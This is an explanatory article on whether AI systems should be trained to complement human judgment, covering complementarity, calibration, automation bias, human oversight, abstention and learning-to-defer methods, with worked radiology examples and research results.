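# Should AI systems be trained to complement human judgment rather than replace it?

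## What it means for an AI to complement human judgment

An AI system complements human judgment when a person working with it makes better decisions than either would make alone. Developers, however, have typically trained models to be as accurate as possible on their own and left users to get good results from them. Greater accuracy often makes a model a better complement to human judgment, but not always.

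Suppose a developer is building a model to detect bleeding in CT scans of the head, and a radiologist will use it when making diagnoses. Of 100 difficult scans, sixty come from patients with earlier brain surgery, and the radiologist reads these reliably. The other forty show faint early bleeds, which the radiologist usually misses. There is too little training data for the model to learn both kinds. A developer who wants the most accurate model will have it learn the first kind, because that yields more correct answers. But the radiologist already reads those scans correctly, so the model adds almost nothing. A developer who wants the radiologist and model to be most accurate together will have it learn the second kind. The model alone is then right on only forty scans, but together they can get nearly all 100 right, provided the radiologist knows when to follow the model.

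Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) made this argument more generally in *Learning to Complement Humans*. They wrote that a model that cannot master every case should use its limited capacity on the cases people find hard and draw on human expertise for the rest. If the model could learn all 100 scans, the developer would not have to choose among them. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) compared the problem to doubles tennis, where the best-ranked player is not necessarily the best partner. Their reasoning depends more on how people use advice. If users accept a model's confident recommendations and work out the uncertain cases themselves, extra accuracy on the uncertain cases doesn't help them, but a model that is confidently right more often saves them work. Bansal and colleagues therefore scored the team on the quality of its final decisions,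 minus a penalty for human effort.

Both arguments assume that a person stays involved in the decision. In medicine, that assumption is now in dispute. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". But a JAMA opinion article published the same week, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI alone is likely to give better care in cognitive tasks than physicians working with AI.

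### Three ways to arrange a team

What it means to train an AI to complement a person depends on how the two work together. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic workflows from which most others derive.

The most common arrangement is the AI-advised decision, in which the AI makes a recommendation and the person makes the final choice, as when a radiologist uses a classifier. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that the person may take the advice, reject it, or arrive at an answer that neither the person nor the AI had at the start. For example, a doctor who suspects one disease may look again when the software proposes another, and settle on a third.

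Alternatively, a fixed rule can combine the two judgments. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, by merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. One rule that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse uses Bayes' theorem. In a made-up case, the classifier puts the chance of bleeding at 60%, and the radiologist answers "no bleed". In past records, this radiologist gave that answer for 10% of the scans that contained a bleed and 95% of those that did not. Multiplying gives 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 for bleeding and 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 for no bleeding, so the combined chance of bleeding is 0.06 / 0.44, or about 14%. The rule assumes that, given the true diagnosis, the radiologist's answer is independent of the classifier's output, so the 14% is wrong if both tend to misread the same blurred images.

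The remaining option is delegation, where each case goes either to the model or to a person. Online platforms moderate content this way. Software removes obviously prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to people, who can draw on cultural context. Training a system to decide who handles each case is called learning to defer.

Under delegation, the person who receives a case doesn't need to see the model's answer, and the result depends on how well the system sorts the cases. With advice, the person sees the answer every time and has to decide how much weight to give it. A model that works well in one arrangement may therefore work poorly in another.

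### Complementarity and augmentation

Researchers compare a human-AI team with two different baselines, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for a team that performs better than the human alone, and "synergy", or complementarity, for a team that performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity in terms of error, requiring the team's loss to be smaller than both the human's and the AI's.

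In an invented example, a radiologist reads 70 of 100 scans correctly, the AI reads 85 correctly, and the radiologist with the AI's advice reads 80 correctly. The advice helped, so this is augmentation, but it is not complementarity, because the hospital would have had five more correct diagnoses by using the AI's answers alone. The totals leave out a lot, so it helps to split them by whether the AI was right (again with invented figures).

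| | Correct where the AI is right (85 scans) | Correct where the AI is wrong (15 scans) | Correct in all (100 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| AI alone | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Radiologist with AI advice | 77 | 3 | 80 |

The eight scans that the AI gets wrong and the unaided radiologist gets right form the complementarity region. They are the only scans on which choosing the radiologist's answer over the AI's can improve on the AI's score. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the size of this region the opportunity and its counterpart the risk. Here the risk is the 23 scans that the AI gets right and the unaided radiologist gets wrong. Someone who always knew whose answer to take would score 85 + 8 = 93. The advised radiologist in the table scores well below that, and below the AI too.

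The right baseline depends on whether the AI could be used alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing a human-AI team with an unaided human serves an important purpose where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where full automation is an option, a team that is less accurate than the AI alone needs a justification other than accuracy.

Complementarity is also weaker evidence of a good team than it sounds. It is relative, so a team that is right on 45% of cases achieves it if its members alone are right on 40% and 42%. It ignores the size of the gain and the time spent getting it, so one extra correct scan in a thousand counts even if every scan then takes twice as long. An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of patients. Calculating complementarity also requires the true answers, so nobody can tell when making a decision whether the team is achieving it. Ferrario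 and colleagues raise all of these points and conclude that complementarity is better treated as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable than as a gold standard on its own.

### Calibration, automation bias and appropriate reliance

To identify the eight scans in the complementarity region, the radiologist needs some sign of when the AI is likely to be wrong. The obvious sign is the AI's stated confidence, which is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right. If a calibrated classifier makes 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be correct.

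A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without being skilled. If 5% of all scans show a bleed, a classifier that labels every scan "no bleed" with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated across the whole set but will never find a bleed. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. Confidence scores are more useful to someone deciding about a particular patient when they match how often the classifier is right within finer groups, such as scans after surgery or scans of infants.

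Good confidence figures do not help a person who has stopped checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a radiologist misses a bleed that the software did not flag. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong output, for instance by ordering treatment for a bleed that is not there.

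The real cases come from outside medicine. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. At the UK Post Office, a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Users accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that these were wrong.

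The desired behaviour is instead appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The advised radiologist in the table does both. Since each scan has only two possible answers, the 12 mistakes in the right-hand group are cases of following the AI when it was wrong, and the 8 in the left-hand group are cases of overruling it when it was right.

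Frequent agreement with a good system is not evidence of appropriate reliance. A radiologist who approved everything the AI produced would score 85, five points more than the one in the table, but would catch none of its errors. Raees and Papangelis describe such a user as merely complying with the system. Blanket compliance also rules out complementarity, because a team that always gives the AI's answer cannot outperform the AI.

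### Better decisions and a working check

People want human-AI teams for two easily confused purposes. One is to make better decisions, such as diagnosing more patients correctly or making fewer bad loans. The other is to keep an effective human check on the AI, so that someone notices when it fails and can intervene.

European Union law treats human oversight of high-risk AI as a check on the system. Under the AI Act, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people assigned to it must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to remain aware of automation bias. The Act does not require the person and the system together to be more accurate than the system alone.

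In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding forms. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they do this without spoiling good outputs, up to the point where the team performs better than either the people or the AI alone. On this account, complementarity is the most ambitious form of oversight, and human checks can be useful without achieving it.

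In the table, the AI's advice improves the radiologist's diagnoses but makes the radiologist a much worse check on the AI. The radiologist's score rose from 70 to 80 with advice, but the number of the AI's 15 errors on which the radiologist was right fell from 8 to 3. For this reason, Shi and colleagues report how often people are right when the AI is wrong, separately from their overall accuracy.

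The opposite can happen as well. A suspicious radiologist might catch 12 of the AI's 15 errors but wrongly overrule it on 25 of the 85 scans it had read correctly. That makes 72 correct diagnoses, far below the AI's 85. Whether the hospital should mind depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the 12 errors caught were missed bleeds that would have killed the patients, and the 25 false alarms each lead to a second scan, the check is probably worthwhile, and counting correct diagnoses is the wrong way to judge it.

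A person can have a formal place in a decision process without overseeing it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish people whose contribution is necessary for any decision to be made from people who stand outside the process and can correct it. They liken the former to a gate and the latter to a switch. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is a gate and provides no oversight. One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that taking part in a process may weaken the critical distance needed to oversee it. In Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, different people hold the roles. Front-line radiologists or emergency clinicians read the scans with the AI, while a senior radiologist audits the decisions and a safety officer watches for drift in the system's performance.

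AI safety researchers have a further reason to care about the check, because people are often reviewing the output of another AI system, and their verdicts feed back into training. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) use the term "amplified oversight" for combining people and AI to supervise AI systems, even ones that surpass human experts. Their combined judgment could be better than either's alone if people and models make different mistakes, but people who have merely learned to agree with the model add nothing to its judgment.

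Whether developers should train AI systems to improve the joint performance of the human-AI pair therefore depends on which training objectives reward complementarity, and on whether people working with models achieve it in practice. It also depends on how this training affects human oversight, since the advised radiologist in the table would score higher than the unaided one under an objective that counts only the pair's correct answers.

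## Training a model to abstain or hand cases to a person

The simplest way to leave some decisions to people is to let a model decline to answer, which researchers call abstention or the reject option. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline cases, and worked out how its error rate depends on the share it declines. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. If a model has probability p of being right, its average loss from answering is 1 − p. It should therefore answer when 1 − p is at most c, meaning its confidence p is at least 1 − c. If a hospital considers a second reading of a scan one-fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the software should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

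*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, a bleeding detector whose probabilities for "no bleed" are too high would need a stricter threshold for that answer than for "bleed".

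### Abstention in language models

Language models face the same choice when they don't know the answer to a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, argues that common benchmarks encourage them to guess. Nine of the ten benchmarks it examines mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know". The paper proposes that the prompt tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

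That penalty makes t the break-even point. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9.

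The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes an equivalent scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. Abstaining earns 1 − t points less than a right answer, so this is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t.

They tried the scheme on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right. Having the model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed raised the score at every penalty when the prompt stated the stakes.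 Under ordinary marking, this method lowered accuracy, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it.

### From abstention to deferral

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention, whoever takes the case next. But the value of handing over a case depends on how good the person is at that kind of case. For example, a bleeding detector might be 70% confident on each of two scans. One comes from a patient with earlier brain surgery, and the radiologist reads such scans correctly 95% of the time. The other may show a faint early bleed, and the radiologist is right about only half of those. Chow's rule would hand over both scans or neither, because the model's confidence is the same. The hospital would do better to send the post-surgery scan to the radiologist and use the model's answer for the other.

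Learning to defer puts the person's accuracy into the training objective. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the version on which much later work builds. Their system has a classifier h, which predicts the answer, and a rejector r, which either keeps a case x for the classifier (r(x) = 0) or passes it to the person (r(x) = 1). With y for the true answer and m for the person's answer, the deferral loss is the average over all cases of

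1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Each case adds one error if whoever handled it was wrong. The classifier's mistakes on deferred cases cost nothing, and neither do the person's mistakes on cases that the classifier kept. This is a team-aware loss in a very pure form, since it scores only the answers that the team actually gives. Replacing the person's error with a fixed cost c turns it back into Chow's problem.

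In the best possible system, the classifier picks the most likely class, and the rejector defers to the person when their chance of being right is at least as high as that class's probability. In the example, the rejector hands the post-surgery scan to the person, because their 95% chance of being right is higher than the classifier's 70%. It keeps the other scan, because the person's chance there is lower, at 50%. The person may also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, and the rejector has to average over what they might know when it estimates their chance of being right.

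### Deferral as an extra class

The deferral loss counts errors, so a small change to a neural network's weights usually leaves it unchanged, and developers can't use it to work out which way to adjust the weights. To train the network, they need a surrogate loss that changes smoothly with the weights.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class. A bleeding detector with two outputs, "no bleed" and "bleed", gets a third, "defer". The network converts its scores into positive outputs q that add up to 1, and the system takes whichever option has the largest output. On each training case, the loss is

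−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

The part before the second minus sign is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train ordinary classifiers. It is close to zero when the output for the true answer is close to 1, and it grows without limit as that output falls towards zero. The remaining part applies the same loss to the "defer" output, but only if the person got the case right. Otherwise, the network trains like an ordinary classifier, and deferring does not lower the loss. When the person was right, raising either the output for the true answer or the "defer" output lowers the loss, but raising one limits how high the other can go because the outputs have to add up to 1.

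Over many similar cases, the better decision-maker wins. Suppose that for a certain kind of scan the probability of "no bleed" is 0.7 and that of "bleed" is 0.3, while the radiologist is right 80% of the time. The average loss is then

−0.7 log q(no bleed) − 0.3 log q(bleed) − 0.8 log q(defer)

The sum is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 1.8, so the best outputs are 0.7/1.8, 0.3/1.8 and 0.8/1.8. If the radiologist is right only 60% of the time, the weights add up to 1.6. The table compares the best outputs in the two cases.

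| Output | Radiologist right 80% of the time | Radiologist right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No bleed | 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 | 0.7/1.6 = 0.44 |
| Bleed | 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 | 0.3/1.6 = 0.19 |
| Defer | 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 | 0.6/1.6 = 0.38 |
| Decision | Defer | Answer "no bleed" |

In both columns the system does what the optimal rule requires. This holds in general, because dividing all the weights by the same total doesn't change which is largest. The division does mean, though, that the outputs shouldn't be read as probabilities. The network gives "no bleed" an output of 0.39 when its probability is 0.7. The formula q(defer)/(1 − q(defer)) recovers the radiologist's accuracy, which here is 0.44/0.56, or about 0.8. But if imperfect training leaves q(defer) at 0.6, the formula gives 1.5, and an accuracy can't exceed 1.

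Mozannar and Sontag also added a weight, α, to the classifier's part of the loss on cases that the person got right. Setting α = 1 gives the loss above, while lowering it to 0 removes any reward for learning the right answer to those cases, so training focuses on the ones that the person gets wrong. Developers choose α by trying several values.

Lowering α also makes the system more likely to defer. Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example, who is right 60% of the time, is equally accurate whether or not there is a bleed. With α = 0, only the 40% of cases that the radiologist gets wrong count towards the classes, so the weights become 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for "no bleed", 0.12 for "bleed" and 0.6 for "defer". The system therefore defers, even though the radiologist is right less often than the model would be. A low α helps only if the gain from specialising outweighs such mistakes.

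### Training both parts together or one after the other

The obvious alternative to joint training is to work in stages. A developer trains the most accurate classifier possible, trains a second model to predict when the person will be right, and defers whenever the person's estimated chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this reaches the same optimum as joint training, because the best classifier under the deferral loss and the most accurate stand-alone classifier both pick the most likely class on every case. The person's strengths affect which classifier is best only when limited data or a limited model keeps it from doing as well as possible on every case.

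Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases. The person classifies the larger group perfectly, partly by using information that the model doesn't have. The model's classifier can only separate the classes with a straight line, which works well for the smaller group but not for the larger one. If developers train the classifier alone, they fit the line to make the fewest errors over both groups, and it will probably work for neither. Adding a rejector afterwards doesn't change that line. Joint training can fit the line to the smaller group and have the rejector send the larger group to the person.

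They tested the idea on 200 sets of artificial data with ten measurements per case. With α = 0, which gives up the theoretical guarantee, joint training beat the staged method by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1) and matched a system that was given each case's group in advance. With α at 0.5 or 1, joint training did no better than the staged method, because training still pushed the network to fit the group it could not learn.

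Limited data, like a limited model, can give joint training an advantage over staged training. In a test on small photographs in ten categories, a simulated person recognised five categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right on 70.1% of cases and the staged one on 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute part of the difference to the staged method having to train two networks instead of one. With all 50,000 training images, the advantage averaged about one percentage point across simulated people of different ability. The two methods were nearly level at classifying tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, at 92.9% and 92.4% in one comparison.

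These results support building a complementary model when the model is small or data is scarce. They give much less reason to give up stand-alone accuracy in a large model with plenty of data, at least when the system delegates whole cases.

### When a perfect pair exists but training misses it

Training the two parts together is also harder computationally. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied a basic version with two possible answers, in which the classifier and the rejector each divide the cases with a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two measurements. When a single line can separate the two answers perfectly, standard methods find it quickly. Mozannar and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can reliably find a classifier and rejector that together have an error rate even slightly below 50%, although an error-free pair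 exists. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, are different, as most researchers believe.

The argument uses the case of a person who always answers "no". The team can then answer "yes" only when the rejector leaves the case to the classifier and the classifier answers "yes". Finding a perfect rejector and classifier therefore means finding two lines that together separate exactly the "yes" cases from the rest. Computer scientists already knew that this problem is hard, even when the result only has to be slightly better than chance.

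The theorem covers the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the search for the best pair as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that commercial software can solve exactly at moderate sizes. They created artificial data with 30 measurements per case for which a perfect pair existed. The program and a new loss they had designed both came close to zero error. None of the earlier methods they tried did, including Mozannar and Sontag's loss and the staged method. On noisier data, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the program reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%.

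When the person is right, the new loss takes the logarithm of the combined probability of the two acceptable outputs, −2 log(q(y) + q(defer)), whereas Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a separate logarithm for each. Suppose the person gets a case right and the model puts probability 0.98 on "defer" and 0.01 on the true answer. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is −log 0.98 − log 0.01, or about 4.6, most of it a penalty for putting low probability on the true answer, which the team doesn't need from the model. The new loss is −2 log 0.99, or about 0.02. It therefore lets a model with little capacity defer the cases that the person handles well without learning to answer them.

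That freedom means the classifier may be very poor on the cases it normally hands over, so the hospital can't let the software read everything if the radiologist is off sick. Mozannar and colleagues therefore offer a version that mixes in some ordinary classifier training, and they used it on real data. The new loss did about as well there as the best earlier method on each task, so it had a large advantage only on data built to have a perfect or nearly perfect pair.

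Two kinds of guarantee help to explain these results. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the deferral loss. It is realizable-consistent if minimising it over the type of model in use finds a model that makes no team errors, whenever one of that type exists. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is Bayes-consistent but not realizable-consistent, so its guarantee doesn't cover a model that can only separate cases with straight lines. The 2023 loss is realizable-consistent, but Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether it was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, and described a wider family of losses that includes it.

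The hardness theorem still holds, because the guarantees concern where the minimum of a loss lies, and an algorithm may still fail to reach it. The 2023 loss isn't convex, so training can in principle settle in a dip that isn't the lowest point, although it did reach zero training error in the tests on linear models. The guarantees also don't cover most practical systems, which have a limited model and no perfect pair. Mohri and Zhong's paper partly fills this gap by bounding how far the deferral loss can be from the best that the chosen type of model can achieve. The bounds depend on how close training has come to minimising the surrogate, and they include correction terms that don't always vanish.

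### Several experts, advice and changing staff

With several people to choose from, the optimal rule finds the person most likely to be right on that case and compares their chance of being right with the model's highest class probability. The natural extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives each person a separate "defer" output and adds a reward for everyone who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) explains why this extension goes wrong as the number of people grows.

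Suppose the hospital has ten radiologists, each right on 80% of the scans in the running example. The weights now add up to 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9, so the best output for "no bleed" falls from 0.39 to 0.08. The outputs are still in the right order, but a scan that all ten radiologists read correctly gets eleven times as much weight in training as one they all misread. Much of the training therefore goes into cases where the hospital least needs the model.

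In a test with simulated experts whose abilities overlapped, a team trained this way scored 81.5% with eight experts and 71.2% with thirty-two. The classifier alone scored about 91%, so adding experts made the system worse. Another method rewards only one of the people who were right on each case. This removes the excess weight, but training pushes down the outputs for everyone else who was right, and a specialist in rare cases may never be sent any of them.

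Montreuil and colleagues address this by separating the two jobs. They train the class outputs with ordinary cross-entropy and give each person an independent output that estimates whether that person will be right. On the same test, this method scored about 92% with any number of experts. The differences between methods were much smaller with real human answers, taken from a set of photographs labelled by crowdworkers. The new method scored 96.2%, the other deferral methods between 94.6% and 96.0%, and the classifier alone 89%. This only partly tested choosing among colleagues, because each "expert" was a slot filled by different workers from one image to the next, so the system couldn't learn any individual's strengths.

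This remedy partly returns to training in stages. When the classifier and the estimates of people's reliability use separate networks, the two parts of the loss don't interact. Montreuil and colleagues found that average accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between training them together and training them one after the other. Letting the two parts share a network added roughly 0.4 points. Under this remedy, however, the class outputs no longer get any direct signal about what people are good at. On Mozannar and Sontag's two-group example, a straight-line classifier with its own network would fail just as it does when trained alone. The losses that let a classifier specialise therefore still have an advantage in principle for models with limited capacity. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended both consistency guarantees to several experts. Their results cover joint training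 and also training a rejector for an already fixed classifier, which requires further assumptions when there are more than two experts.

Sometimes the system must also decide what information to give the person. A fraud investigator might decide better with a customer's full transaction history, which takes time and money to retrieve, while a more experienced colleague might not need it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to choose the expert and the extra information together, before anyone has seen that information. The best choice is the one with the lowest total of expected errors and fees.

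They also show that an obvious training method, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, can pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert's expected cost is 0.10 without the extra information and 0.90 with it, because the information is expensive, while a colleague's cost is 0.20 either way. The best decision is to use the first expert without the information. But one standard version of the method scores each expert by 2√(cost without × cost with) and picks the lowest score. The first expert scores 2√0.09 = 0.6 and the colleague scores 2√0.04 = 0.4, so the system picks the colleague because of an expensive option that nobody would use.

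All of these methods assume that people keep making the same kinds of mistakes they made in the training data. In practice, people get tired, gain experience and go off shift. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the available staff and their reliability change from case to case. The system updates as it handles cases, but it receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. If it sends a scan to one radiologist, it gets no information about how a colleague would have read it.

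They measure performance by regret, the difference between the system's total loss and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Under their assumptions, which include a linear model, regret over T cases grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. The bound on average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about eight times as many cases. The system must also sometimes choose at random to learn about options it would otherwise neglect. In a hospital, that would mean occasionally sending a patient's scan to a reader who it predicts will do worse, which is harder to justify than choosing an advertisement at random.

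### What deferral needs in practice

A developer first needs the true answer to each training case and the answer a person gave. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the true answer from the consensus of three or more radiologists and the person's answer from a radiologist outside that group. A single training case may thus need four expert readings. Their five real datasets contained only about 1,000 to 25,000 cases each, and they give the cost of such data as a reason to prefer simple models. Others, such as Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, used decisions that people had already recorded.

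Developers can train a model to hand cases to a person even when they have human answers for only a small part of the training data. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 photographs and only the true answers for another 50,000. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when people would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of the missing human labels. The system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% for the simulated average annotator. This works because the loss depends only on whether the person was right, not on which wrong answer the person gave.

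That shortcut fails when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and a scan has a 30% chance of showing a bleed. Answering "no bleed" has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and answering "bleed" has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the model should answer "bleed" even though that answer is probably wrong. Whether it should instead defer to a radiologist who is right 80% of the time depends on the kind of errors the radiologist makes. If half are misses and half are false alarms, deferring has an expected harm of 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1, and the model should answer itself. If all are false alarms, the expected harm is only 0.2, and the model should defer.

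Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows penalties like these, as well as one for the person's time, and some of the loss functions in Mohri and Zhong's paper keep their consistency guarantees for any such penalties. Even a small penalty for the person's time can change whether the model should defer. In the earlier example, the radiologist was wrong 20% of the time and the model 30%. If each consultation counts as 0.15 of an error, deferring has an expected penalty of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the model's answer, so the model should answer.

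Average error rates can also hide differences between groups. In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone, 3 points for a simulated person alone, and 45 points for the team that the staged method produced. Joint training did not produce a significantly smaller gap. Mozannar and colleagues' exact method can require equal error rates for two groups, but a developer has to know to add that requirement.

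Finally, the optimal rule doesn't account for people's limited time. If a person were slightly better than the model at everything, the rule would send them every case. A developer can cap the share of deferred cases during training, as Mozannar and colleagues' exact method allows, or raise the threshold for deferring afterwards. Under a cap, the model should defer the cases where the person improves accuracy most, which may not be the ones where the model is least confident. If the model is 60% confident about one scan and the radiologist would be right 65% of the time, deferring raises expected accuracy by five percentage points. If the model is 80% confident about another scan and the radiologist would be right 99% of the time, deferring raises it by nineteen.

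Comparisons of accuracy can mislead if they ignore how much work each system leaves to people. In the photograph test with 5,000 human-labelled images, Mozannar and Sontag's best system was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the staged method, but it deferred 48% of the images to people, while the staged method deferred 21%. A hospital with too few radiologists might reasonably prefer the less accurate system.

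## Training an adviser for the team's result

A deferral system chooses who answers each case, so its loss can score the chosen answer. But when a person makes the final decision, an adviser's loss has to include a model of how people use advice in order to score the team's result. If that model is wrong, the adviser will be trained to help people who use advice differently from its actual users.

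### Why a less accurate adviser can be better

Bansal and colleagues assume that the user either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct final decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the case alone also deducts λ points for time and effort, and a user who does so has the same probability a of being right in every case.

If the AI is right with probability p, accepting its answer earns p − (1 − p)β on average, while solving the case earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

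p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Bansal and colleagues assume that the user trusts the AI's stated confidence as a measure of p and follows this rule exactly. In their main experiments λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a = 1, so the user never makes a mistake but finds the work burdensome. The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, and the user always earns 0.5 by solving a case.

Errors below the threshold therefore don't lower the team's score any further. In an invented example, two calibrated models each read 100 scans. Both are 95% confident on the scans where the radiologist accepts their advice, and those scans earn an average of 0.9 points each.

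| | Scans at 95% confidence | Remaining scans | Model's own accuracy | Team's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50, at 70% confidence | 82.5% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 70 | 30, at 50% confidence | 81.5% | 0.78 |

Model B is less accurate but a better adviser, because the radiologist has to read only 30 scans instead of 50. The only benefit is the time saved. The team makes more mistakes with Model B, an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5, because the radiologist checks fewer scans. When a = 1, no adviser can make the team more accurate than the person alone.

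### Results on real data

Bansal and colleagues used the negative of the team's expected utility as the training loss. This loss is flat wherever the user would solve the case, so those cases can't show how to adjust the model. A model with random starting weights is uncertain about almost everything, which leaves almost every case to the user, and training it changed nothing. They therefore started from a model already trained in the ordinary way to be as accurate as possible.

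The table shows how the new loss changed linear models, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Training is meant to raise expected utility. Realised utility counts the points the simulated team earned.

| Prediction task | Accuracy after ordinary training | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
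| Credit risk (German) | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Death in hospital | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Artificial data (two moons) | 0.885 | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Artificial data (built to fit the argument) | 0.858 | −0.165 | +0.102 | +0.061 |

On the hospital data, the model changed as intended. It made more high-confidence predictions and lost accuracy mainly where it was uncertain. Yet realised utility fell on all four real datasets, including the hospital data. It also fell on all four when Bansal and colleagues used small neural networks instead of linear models.

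The FICO result is the most extreme. The retrained model was uncertain about every applicant, so the user solved every case, and expected and realised utility were both exactly 0.5, the score of a person with no AI. Compared with the ordinary model, this raised expected utility from 0.487 but lowered realised utility from 0.575, so training turned a useful adviser into one that the user always ignored. Bansal and colleagues suggest that constant uncertainty may make sense on the FICO data, because the ordinary model's expected utility was lower than the person's. However, its realised utility was higher than the person's, which is evidence against their suggestion.

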